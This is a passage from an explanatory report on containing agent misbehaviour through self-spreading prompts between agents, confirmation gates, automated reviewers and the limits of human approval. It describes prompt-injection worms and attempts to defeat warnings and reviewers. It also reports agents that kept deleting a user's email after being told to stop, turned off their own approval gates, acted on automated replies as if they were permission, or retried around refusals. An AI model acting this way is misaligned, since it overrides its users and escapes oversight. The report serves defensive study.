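Agents that kept the text elsewhere mostly failed to spread it because they never brought it up with the next agent. At a 55 percent success rate, R reaches 1 when an infected agent meets about two others. At 17 percent, the agent has to meet about six. Stopping agents from editing their identity files could therefore slow this kind of spread considerably, although the researchers did not test that.

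Resistance to one kind of text did not always carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but both were susceptible to the action texts in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in both tests. It refused to spread the text and warned the next agent, even when the researchers wrote the text into its identity file. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its identity file was empty.

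Agents were also better protected when they had other work to do, mostly because infected agents focused on that work and didn't pass the text on. Agents were more suspicious when told they were talking over a social network.

### Why rewording defeats a counter

Agents in the chain often reworded an idea, and its content drifted. A message promoting American dominance turned into one about the Linux systems the agents ran on. In such cases, the infection rate did not fall even as the original idea was lost.

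A counter attached to the text would restart each time an agent reworded it. Software that searched for similar wording would catch close copies but miss versions that had changed more. In a longer test of 20 hops, the surviving copies of two of the four action texts were very different from the originals, and a few altered versions spread better than the text they came from.

The harness could keep the count outside the text, as OpenClaw does for sub-agents, and attach it to everything an agent writes after reading a message. But as the last section explained, an agent that reads a lot of mail would soon have a high count on everything it sends.

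### A short warning and a limited risk

The most effective defence in *Mind Viruses* was one paragraph in the agent's identity file. It warned of self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. With this warning, the action texts stopped spreading entirely. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the text from its own file.

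The researchers then tried to develop texts that would defeat the warning. They tested more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one hop. They suggest this is because, to keep spreading, a text needs clear instructions to pass it on, and the warning describes such instructions. They do not rule out that a more sophisticated attack could succeed.

Warnings were much less effective against AgentWorm, perhaps partly because they covered changes to an agent's configuration, not requests to pass something on. Like any instruction to a model, a warning can fail. But it adds almost no overhead and, unlike a hop counter, still works when the message's wording changes.

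The researchers also looked for signs of such spread on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Among 1.4 million posts up to March 2026, they found about 2,000 attempts to start it, by about 400 authors. Nearly all the resulting activity came from a few accounts posting repeatedly, and it faded soon after they stopped. In the most prominent case, some other agents followed the post's instructions, but the researchers found no sign of a second hop. Limits on how often each account could post would have reduced this activity far more than a hop limit.

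In a private copy of Moltbook, the researchers could write posts that infected one agent, but that agent's posts did not infect any others. The message got lost among other posts and in the agent's rewording. The researchers had some success only when they combined the text with an install script that overwrote the agent's identity file.

They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Effective texts take effort to develop and often fail on other models, and an attacker who controls one agent in a team can often reach the shared machine without infecting the rest. They expect the danger to grow if companies give sensitive permissions to specialised agents that outsiders can reach only through several others. Clearing an infection could also be difficult, because infected agents left running could reinfect those that have been reset.

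### How the network's layout changes spread

The coding team had only six agents, while Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. In each round, pairs of agents tried to choose the same one of two words, using their memory of their last five attempts. To make such large groups practical, the simulation used recorded choice patterns from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, instead of running the models live.

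For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest when everyone could interact with everyone, and slowest when each had only four fixed contacts. Llama agents agreed faster with fewer contacts for some word pairs. With QwQ-32B, four contacts made agreement 1.3 to 12.2 times slower, depending on the word pair. With 16 contacts it was at most 1.8 times slower, and with 256 there was almost no difference. If messages spread similarly between working agents, limiting each agent to a few dozen contacts will do little to slow them.

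The study also measured how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a word that everyone has settled on. These agents always used the other word. The most uneven network had 10,000 agents. Half of them had four or five contacts, while a few hubs had up to 100. In very large networks, this kind of distribution removes the epidemic threshold.

| Position of the stubborn agents | Median share needed to overturn the word |
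|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% |
| Random | 16% |
| Agents with the fewest contacts | 35% |

Starting at hubs took the least effort in every condition tested. The stubborn agents broke no rules and sent nothing that a filter would flag as an attack.

Restricting contacts can slow the spread of a new habit, but it can also make an established one easier to overturn. With Phi-4, overturning the group's preferred word took 29 percent of agents when everyone could interact, but only 13 percent when each had four contacts. This may be because one or two stubborn agents can dominate a small circle of contacts. Sparse networks needed fewer agents in five of the eight combinations of model and direction, but they needed more for Llama's preferred words.

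Agents in this game choose a word, which differs from passing on a planted instruction, and they need repeated contact before they change. The results are therefore better evidence for the importance of hubs than for any particular number of contacts.

### What contact restrictions add to a numerical limit

A numerical limit restricts how many messages an agent sends, but not where they go. Twenty messages a day may all stay within one team or reach twenty different teams. A rule on who may contact whom blocks some routes, and because it doesn't rely on a count, an agent can't get around it by rewording a message.

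Agent software already includes such rules. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, sub-agents by default have no tools for messaging other sessions. Each reports only to the agent that created it, so two sub-agents cannot start an exchange like the one between Ash and Flux. In Claude Code, a user can make a session hold or refuse messages from other sessions and require approval before any message leaves the computer.

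Suppose a company has 200 agents in ten teams of 20. Agents may message only their own team, except that one coordinator in each team may also message the other coordinators. An outbreak that starts with one agent can reach the other 19 in its team, but it spreads further only if the coordinator passes it on. If the company finds the outbreak before that happens, it has 20 agents to reset instead of 200, and agents in other teams can't reinfect them.

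The coordinator is the weak point because it receives messages from everyone in its team. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of adopting any one message. If all 19 teammates are infected and each sends it one message, the chance that it adopts at least one rises to 62 percent, assuming that each message has an independent effect. The ten coordinators are also hubs, and make up only 5 percent of the agents.

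Numerical limits are therefore most useful at the coordinators. Capping the number of messages a coordinator accepts from its team lowers its chance of infection, and tightly limiting what it sends to other coordinators slows any spread between teams. The other 190 agents can then have looser limits for work within their own team.

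## Confirmation gates: holding an action until a person approves it

A confirmation gate holds an agent's action until a person approves it, and cancels the action if the person refuses or never answers. The person can catch a wrong price notice, which rate limits, recipient caps and hop limits would treat the same as a correct one because they don't check what a message contains. People are slow and tire of being asked, so a gate suits only a small share of what an agent does.

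### The two-step send

*The Reply-All That Wasn't*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes the kind of mistake a gate should catch. A user asks an agent to "let Karen know we're done". The agent's contact search returns the address of Karen's team, and the agent sends it three paragraphs of internal news, including a frank remark about whether a customer will renew. Forty people receive the message, and one of them works for that customer. The post names no company, so the story may be a composite, but this kind of mistake can happen without an attacker or a software fault.

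The post recommends splitting the email tool into one that only proposes a message and another that sends it after ordinary code has looked up who would receive it. With approval added, the process has six steps.

| Step | What happens | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | The agent submits the complete action, and nothing leaves yet | The person hears about the action after it has taken effect |
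| 2. Lookup | Ordinary code works out the real recipients and effects | The person approves "Karen" and forty people get the message |
| 3. Rule | Code decides whether the action needs approval | Every action waits for a person, or the agent chooses what to ask about |
| 4. Preview | A person sees the full text, the recipients and their number | The person approves the agent's description, which may be wrong |
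| 5. Binding | The approval covers only that text and those recipients | The agent can change the message after approval |
| 6. Single execution | The gate carries out the action once | A retry sends the message again |

The lookup should not use a language model, which might repeat the agent's misunderstanding. It can use the code that expands mailing lists to enforce a recipient cap, or code that lists the files a deletion would remove. By tianpan.co's estimate, the lookup and related checks add about 20 milliseconds to each outgoing action.

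The preview has to show the action itself, because an agent that has misread its task will also summarise it wrongly. *Actions and approvals*, eesel's documentation for a customer-service agent, describes how the agent pauses, stores the proposed action and alerts its approvers, who see the exact reply or refund amount. For the wrong price notice, the preview would show the full text and the number 2,000.

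Software can check that a message is still the one a person approved by computing a fingerprint of its text and recipient list, a short code that changes if any character does. It computes one fingerprint for the preview and another just before sending, then compares them. The recipient list should name each individual recipient rather than a mailing list, which may gain members while the message waits. EMILIA Protocol's *MCP authorization best practices*, a vendor's proposal, ties each approval to one tool, one agent and one set of inputs, and requires the approval to be recent.

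An approved action can have a different effect if its surroundings change before it runs. For example, a person may approve a browser agent's click at a certain point on a page, but the page may then shift and put a different button there. Sample code from OpenAI therefore checks the target again after approval and refuses the click if the target has moved.

Ensuring that an approved action runs only once is difficult. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, now lets a tool pause partway through a call to ask for more input. The agent's software resumes the call by sending the request again. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* cites guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not itself prevent a repeated request from doing the work twice. A gate can solve this by numbering each approval and marking it as used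 just before sending the messages. If the software then crashes, the customers may get nothing and somebody has to check whether the messages went out, but that is easier to fix than 2,000 duplicates.

### Why the gate belongs in the harness or the service

The OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's email in February 2026 had been told to ask first, but no gate enforced the instruction. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot of the conversation. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". After compaction removed that instruction, the agent ran commands to trash every email in her inbox from before February 15 that was not on a keep list.

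At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it continued. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed all the running processes, according to Windows Central. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were lost.

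A gate in the harness would have held the first deletion whether or not the model still had the instruction. The gate would have needed to cover typed commands as well as email tools, because the agent worked from a command line. Checking commands is difficult because a short script can delete thousands of emails without naming any of them.

A stronger safeguard is to give the agent no way to take the action itself. Yue's agent needed only read access to suggest deletions. A separate program could have held the access token that permits deletion and used it only on emails she had approved. As long as the agent cannot read that token, it cannot delete anything. A mail service can likewise accept drafts from the agent and send them only after a person approves them.

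Yue's messages telling the agent to stop had the same weakness as her original instruction, because they also reached the model as text. A stop button has to act on the harness, which can refuse further tool calls and end programs already running.

The agent must also not be able to change the gate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulations that reran its employees' past coding tasks with the new model. In one, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. The model gave the helper every available action in the chat, source-control and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions and put the helper on a schedule, all without asking. A person therefore needs to approve changes to the gate's settings too, on a screen the agent cannot operate.

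### What should trigger a request for approval

| Trigger | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Everything the harness can identify | Harmful actions among so many prompts that people stop reading them |
| More than a set number of recipients | Mass mailings and posts in large channels | Long runs of small messages |
| Any recipient outside the organisation | Messages to customers and strangers | Spread among the organisation's own agents |
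| Actions that are hard to undo | Sent email, payments and permanent deletions | Edits that other agents read before anyone reverses them |
| A model's judgement of risk | Unusual harms that no rule lists | Whatever the model misjudges |

Whether a confirmation gate would have stopped past incidents depends on which actions it holds. A rule about outside recipients would have caught the AI Village's thank-you emails, but a fan-out threshold would not. The deletion of Yue's email had no recipients, so only a rule covering deletions or every action would have caught it reliably.

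A confirmation gate can have several triggers. tianpan.co suggests requiring approval for any message to an outsider, internal messages to more than ten people and every post in a public channel. Under the broader rule in Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the company's office assistant asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. Software can apply Mistral's rule without counting recipients or judging content, but users must approve every calendar entry.

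None of these thresholds reliably stops chain spread. An affected agent that writes to five colleagues' agents at a time never exceeds an internal threshold of ten. A running total, like the renewable allowance described earlier, is a better trigger. If the agent needs approval after every ten recipients and the adoption probability is 5 percent, R stays at or below 0.5 until somebody renews the allowance. At the high adoption probability of 69 percent, the allowance would have to be a single recipient to keep R below 1, so nearly every message to another agent would need approval.

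Standing approvals can defeat a confirmation gate even when its trigger is well chosen. Mistral's users can allow a function for the rest of a session, so approving one harmless email this way may let every later email in that session go out without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed their coding agent to run any command beginning with "python", which can run a program that does almost anything.

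A fixed restriction sometimes works better than a confirmation prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* explains how an agent's builder can allow it to email only addresses at a particular domain. If the agent never needs to email anyone outside that domain, this restriction prevents it from doing so without requiring a person to review each attempt.

### Single approvals, samples, second reviewers and delays

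The simplest form is a single approval, in which the person who gave the agent its task reviews each action. This person knows what they meant, and would probably notice that Karen's team was the wrong recipient. But they are less likely to catch an error in their own request. A manager who gives the agent the wrong price may well approve the notice that contains it.

A second person can catch such errors if they have the right information, such as the price list when reviewing a price notice. Exchange Online's moderated mailing lists already use this kind of second-person review. Because it adds a longer wait and takes up a second person's time, it is practical only for large mailings, payments and changes to permissions.

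When an agent prepares many similar messages, a person can approve the batch after reading a sample. Suppose an agent has written 200 individual emails and a reviewer reads 20 chosen at random. If all 200 contain the wrong price, the reviewer will see it in the first one. If 20 are wrong, the sample has an 11 percent chance of missing them all. If only two are wrong, that chance is 81 percent. Sampling therefore works well for repeated mistakes but is likely to miss a single confidential email addressed to the wrong customer. Code has to choose the sample, because an agent might pick its best work. The approval must cover only those 200 finished emails.

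With a cancellable delay, a message goes out after a set time unless someone stops it. This is not a confirmation gate as defined here, because the action can go ahead without a person's approval. Nylas's sending queue allows such a delay for up to 90 seconds. An hour would give people a real chance to look at the message, but at night it would probably still go out unread.

A delay can still reduce R if stopping an agent also cancels its waiting messages. In the earlier example, each affected agent messages two new recipients an hour and R is 0.8. If each agent is active for exactly eight hours, a two-hour delay means its last four messages are never sent, and R falls to 0.6. At ten recipients an hour, the same delay cuts R only from 4 to 3.

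### What the vendors' own agents confirm

In ChatGPT, a user can choose how much a connected app may do without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking before every read or change to allowing all supported actions. One intermediate setting allows only reading, and another allows actions OpenAI rates as low-risk. Actions that may need extra review include sending a message, deleting a file, changing who can see a document and making a purchase. The most permissive setting is not in the account-wide menu, though it may be available for an individual app. Members of a managed workspace cannot permanently approve an app action from a prompt.

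OpenAI also writes a confirmation policy into its agents' instructions. A sample in *Computer use*, an earlier version of OpenAI's developer guide, requires the agent to confirm before it posts, sends or uploads data in a way that changes who can access it, unless the user has already given narrow, specific consent. An instruction such as "Tell Karen we're done" would probably not qualify, because it doesn't specify the wording or the address.

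OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports how often an agent asked for confirmation when it should have. The agent asked before 91.0 percent of relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The rate was 99.9 percent for sending high-stakes messages and 100 percent for payments and changes to permissions. Even at 99.9 percent, an agent that sends 1,000 high-stakes messages has a 63 percent chance of sending at least one without asking.

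OpenAI instead measured outcomes for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026 and has since been succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra. It placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where each task could be completed safely. It ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
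|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented four fifths of the older model's unauthorised transactions but only about a third of its unauthorised messages. With Astra, most of the improvement came from the model and the policy added little. These tests are deliberately hard, so rates of unauthorised actions should be lower in ordinary use. They also measure how well a model follows instructions, so stopping the messages that got through would still require a gate in the harness.

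OpenAI wrote a separate policy for its dots, always-on agents that answer email and Slack messages and hand work to subagents. In one test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks in which the limits of its authority often changed without anyone saying so. It exceeded those limits in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent of runs with ten tasks between them. None of these violations was severe, but they are a reason to tie each approval to a single action, since an agent may carry permission from one task into another. When the user's permission changed explicitly during a task, the dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases.

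Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the company's browser agent. In the manual mode, Claude waits for approval before each action. In the automatic mode, it reviews its own actions, blocks those it considers unsafe and asks the user when needed. In the third mode, it neither asks nor checks. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* says that the side panel for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, starts in the automatic mode, so by default a person confirms only the actions Claude selects. When Anthropic introduced the browser agent in August 2025, it named publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data as actions that needed confirmation.

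In 2025, Google and Microsoft both let a model decide which actions need a person's approval. Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model could mark a proposed action as needing confirmation, and Google's terms required developers to ask the end user. Microsoft trained Fara-7B, a small model that operates a browser, to stop at "critical points" such as sending an email or completing a purchase. The developer's software can hold an action that Google's model has marked, but Fara-7B has to stop itself.

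### What the protocols leave open

Most agents reach outside tools through shared protocols, so a requirement in one protocol could cover many products. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, requires some safeguards and recommends others.

| Provision | Status in MCP |
|---|---|
| Tool servers limit the rate of calls | Required, with no figure given |
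| The agent's software distrusts a tool's description of its own behaviour, unless the server is trusted | Required |
| A person can refuse any tool call | Recommended |
| The agent's software asks the user to confirm sensitive operations | Recommended |
| The user sees a tool's inputs before the call | Recommended |
| How the user and the agent interact | Left open |

A product can therefore comply with MCP without asking a person for approval. The rule about descriptions matters for gates because a tool labeled read-only can still send data. A gate that skips approval for tools with that label relies on the people who wrote the labels to have done so accurately.

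In the 2026 version, tool servers can supply their own buttons and forms, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project says that an action started from one of these goes through the same consent process as a direct tool call. If the agent's software doesn't ask for consent on direct calls, it need not ask here either. When a tool pauses to request input, the agent's software returns the answer as ordinary data, so the tool cannot use it to verify that a person clicked "accept".

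Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google launched in 2025 for agents to give one another tasks, lets an agent mark a task as needing input and wait, but the reply may come from another agent rather than a person. The protocol also lets agents keep their tools and internal workings private. A company whose agent delegates a mailing to a supplier's agent may therefore never see the final recipients, and has to rely on the supplier's confirmation gate.

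### When the approver is another agent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit certain files but not use the network. It used to need a person's approval to do anything else, unless the user had switched the restrictions off. Trębacz and colleagues describe an alternative called Auto-review, in which a second agent considers the request, the user's intentions and the likely effects, and approves or refuses.

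In an illustration of use within OpenAI, Codex takes 10,000 actions, and 720 of them need review. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven. In four of those seven cases, Codex finds a safer way to continue. In the other three, it stops and asks the user, who would otherwise have been asked about all 720.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on artificial cases to measure what it misses. It refused 90.3 percent of actions in which an agent had gone too far on its own, for example by deleting data or weakening security settings. For actions caused by planted instructions, it refused 99.3 percent when the test covered three types of action, and 90.2 percent when the test included other types, such as destructive deletions. Many of the additional misses in the broader test were minor, but testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI warns that Auto-review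 does not guarantee security.

A refusal works only if the first agent accepts it. In tests that began just after a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal 5 percent of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Tenten, a developer blog, reports that adding Auto-review cut unintended behaviour in OpenAI's computer-use tests from 22.0 to 4.3 percent for Sol and from 2.4 to 1.8 percent for Astra.

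These results show that automated review is a useful filter, but it does not replace human confirmation. The reviewer can only use what is written down about the user's wishes, so it cannot detect that the manager meant a different price. It is also a language model that reads text from the same sources as the agent it checks, so the same planted instruction may mislead both.

That matters especially for chain spread. In the earlier example with an R of 4, a reviewer that stopped 90 percent of harmful messages at random would cut R to 0.4 and end the outbreak. But misses are unlikely to be random. If a self-replicating prompt gets past one reviewer, its next copy will probably get past another reviewer running the same model, so R for that prompt stays close to 4.

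Agents can also treat an automated reply as permission. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that in simulated cybersecurity tasks by the UK AI Security Institute, the model tried to ask the user for permission 81 percent of the time. It went ahead 27 percent of the time even though it had received only automated messages, and in some cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated. A harness can prevent this by accepting approval only from a signed-in person on a separate screen, and never from text in the conversation.

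The same rule should apply when one agent supervises others. If a coordinator can approve its subagents' messages, an instruction that takes over the coordinator also controls whether those messages are approved. An operator can still let an agent handle routine approvals, as long as fixed rules send certain actions, such as a mailing to 2,000 customers, to a person whatever the agent decides.

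## How well people review what they are asked to approve

A confirmation gate contains an outbreak only if the people approving requests refuse enough of the harmful ones. If they refuse a share c of the harmful requests, the reproduction number R falls to R × (1 − c). To bring an R of 4 below 1, c must be above 0.75. One-step spread, such as a mass mailing, has no such threshold, so a reviewer who stops half of all wrong mailings halves the number of people who receive one.

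In experiments, people have usually stopped far fewer than three quarters of planted errors. None of these experiments involved messages between agents, so they give only a rough idea of c.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code can ask its user for approval before running a command. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

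We can't tell how well people review requests from the approval rate alone, because most requests are probably sound. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses only that one and approves the other 99.9 percent. Users who approve 97 percent refuse 30, which may or may not include the harmful one.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They are evidently willing to refuse when they see something worth reading, although people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach.

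Approval rates can also rise over time, for good or bad reasons. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Reviewers also wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

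Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than earned trust does, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if the agents' code had improved, and the study did not measure whether it had.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. If harmful sends were equally common in all sessions, skipping those prompts in a quarter of them would limit c to 0.75 even with perfect reviewers, and an R of 4 could not fall below 1.

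*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking.

Some of these users may be supervising the agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. Interrupting works when a developer can still change the code, but it is too late once the agent has sent an email.

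### Experiments with planted errors

To measure c, researchers have to plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers in what it describes as a coding study. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

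The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. The decline may also be partly because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic published the results to support replacing these prompts with an automatic check. But these problems would have to be very large to account for the difference between 13.6 percent and 75 percent.

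People did better in a shorter test with everyday tasks. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They refused 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached and about 6 percent of the actions the task required.

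Their decisions depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. If people refused harmful posts at that same 79 percent rate, an R of 4 would fall to about 0.8. With only 34 people, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63 to 90 percent. The test also made review easier than in ordinary use, because more than a third of the requests were unwanted and the session ended before anyone had seen many prompts.

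Closer inspection takes much longer than people usually spend on an approval prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but participants were told in the instructions that these covered only basic functions. Those who fixed the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task on average, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. In Yan's test, people spent about eight seconds on each approval.

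Participants usually did not realise they had missed something. In 34 of 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An operator therefore cannot find weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

People were least likely to notice a problem when nobody had asked them to look for one. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents that an attacker had manipulated. When people got only a general notice at the start, 8.6 percent reported anything unusual afterwards. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others.

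| Study | What people had to catch | Share caught | An R of 4 would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Actions the user had not asked for | 59.6% | 1.6 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in finished code | 39% | 2.4 |
| Anthropic | A dangerous command among routine prompts | 13.6% | 3.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Signs that an agent was deceiving them | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column only gives a sense of scale, because Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they would have refused an action. An approver who sees "2,000 recipients" on the screen also has an easier task than someone looking for a hidden defect in code.

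### What research on security warnings adds

People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Researchers had studied this effect in computer security warnings long before AI agents began to ask for approval. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) reproduces the abstract of a brain-scanning experiment in which activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further with each repetition. Attention partly recovers overnight but still declines over a working week.

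Approval prompts resemble these warnings because they interrupt work, look alike and nearly always turn out to be harmless. But each prompt describes a different action, which may hold attention better than the same warning repeated. Brain scans also measure only whether people are paying attention, and someone who looks closely at a command may still not understand it well enough to make the right decision.

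Anthropic's drop from 17 to 5 percent fits with habituation, but there is little other evidence from agents. In November 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study of how developers work with coding agents, still left others to test the hypothesis that developers review less carefully in longer sessions.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer receives 10,000 requests, ten of which are harmful. The reviewer catches 80 percent of harmful requests while attentive, but only 30 percent after many prompts, and approves every sound request in both cases. The table shows the results.

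| | Attentive | After many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 8 | 3 |
| Harmful requests approved | 2 | 7 |
| Share of all requests approved | 99.92% | 99.97% |
| An R of 4 becomes | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The tired reviewer approves more than three times as many harmful requests, so an outbreak that would have died out can keep growing. But the approval rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, too little for an operator to notice.

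To keep c above 0.75 overall, this reviewer would have to be attentive for more than 90 percent of harmful requests. If the reviewer is attentive for only the first 50 of 200 prompts in a day and harmful requests can come at any time, c is about 0.43 and R is 2.3.

The reviewer also gets little practice at spotting harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who sees 100 a day will see a harmful one about once every ten working days. If the reviewer wrongly refuses even 1 percent of sound requests, more than nine in ten refusals will be mistakes. A reviewer who learns from those mistakes will refuse less often, including when a request is harmful.

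### Attempts to improve review

The obvious way to improve reviews is to send people fewer approval prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers' attention as a limited resource and finds that sending them too many cases can reduce safety. That result comes from a simulation with 125 actions, and the paper leaves testing with real reviewers to future work.

Yan tested two ways of reducing prompts, and neither improved review. In one group, a language model approved the actions it judged safe and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unwanted actions and cut prompts from 18 to 10, but people then refused only 53.9 percent of the seven. In another group, people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions, mostly because they approved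 them when asked. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so reducing prompts might still help people who face hundreds.

Any rule that removes prompts also has to keep sending nearly all harmful requests to the reviewer. If the reviewer in the example stays attentive and catches 80 percent of the harmful requests they see, at least 94 percent must reach them for c to exceed 0.75. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the methods in commercial products either let more actions through without a person seeing them or depend on a correctly configured sandbox.

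Asking people to approve a plan is more promising than asking them to approve each step. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study with 48 participants, found that agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through plans. But people were not correspondingly better at stopping the problematic actions that did appear. A plan for a mailing could include the recipient list, so the person decides who will receive the mailing before the agent writes anything.

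Clearer previews have had limited benefits. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned an agent's record of its work to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Yan's prompts named the data, recipient or amount involved, but people still approved 40 percent of the unwanted actions.

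A preview still has to show what an action will do. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports of damaged files. One prompt was a request to run a setup script, which looked routine but could have contained any code. Even a careful user could not have learned from the prompt what the script did.

There is little direct evidence on highlighting unusual recipients, but Li and colleagues tested a similar measure, an alert that interrupted people as soon as the agent's output looked suspicious. It raised the share who noticed a problem from 8.6 to 25 percent, while a small reminder beside every answer raised it to 20 percent. The alert helped more when people could easily check the output. It raised the share from 9.8 to 50 percent for web searches, but only from 9.3 to 15 percent for an email agent.

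A useful highlight would therefore need to state a fact that a person can judge at once, such as "this address is outside the company and has never received mail from you". With that highlight, a reviewer might have caught the message meant for Karen. It would help less against chain spread, because agents that write to each other every day are not unusual recipients.

Changing the appearance of prompts helps hold people's attention. *From Warning to Wallpaper* tested security warnings whose appearance kept changing. In brain scans of 25 people, attention to these warnings declined significantly less than attention to ordinary ones. The researchers then tested the four most effective designs on 80 people's own computers, using mouse movements as a sign of attention. Neither measure shows whether people made better decisions, and changing a prompt's colour does not make a recipient list easier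 to check.

Feedback may have a larger effect. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first-round solutions had performed. Practice may account for some of the improvement. The extra care may also fade quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

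Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose rotating reviewers and planting known errors. Planted errors would also let an operator measure c. Out of 20 planted errors, the attentive reviewer in the example would catch about 16 and the tired one about six. Without them, the operator would need about 20,000 ordinary requests to get 20 harmful ones, and might not learn which of those the reviewer missed. The harness must discard a planted request even if the reviewer approves it.

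### Leaving only doubtful cases to people

Automatic screening changes what the reviewer sees. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model checks the actions that fixed rules do not already allow. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for approval. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the model blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far.

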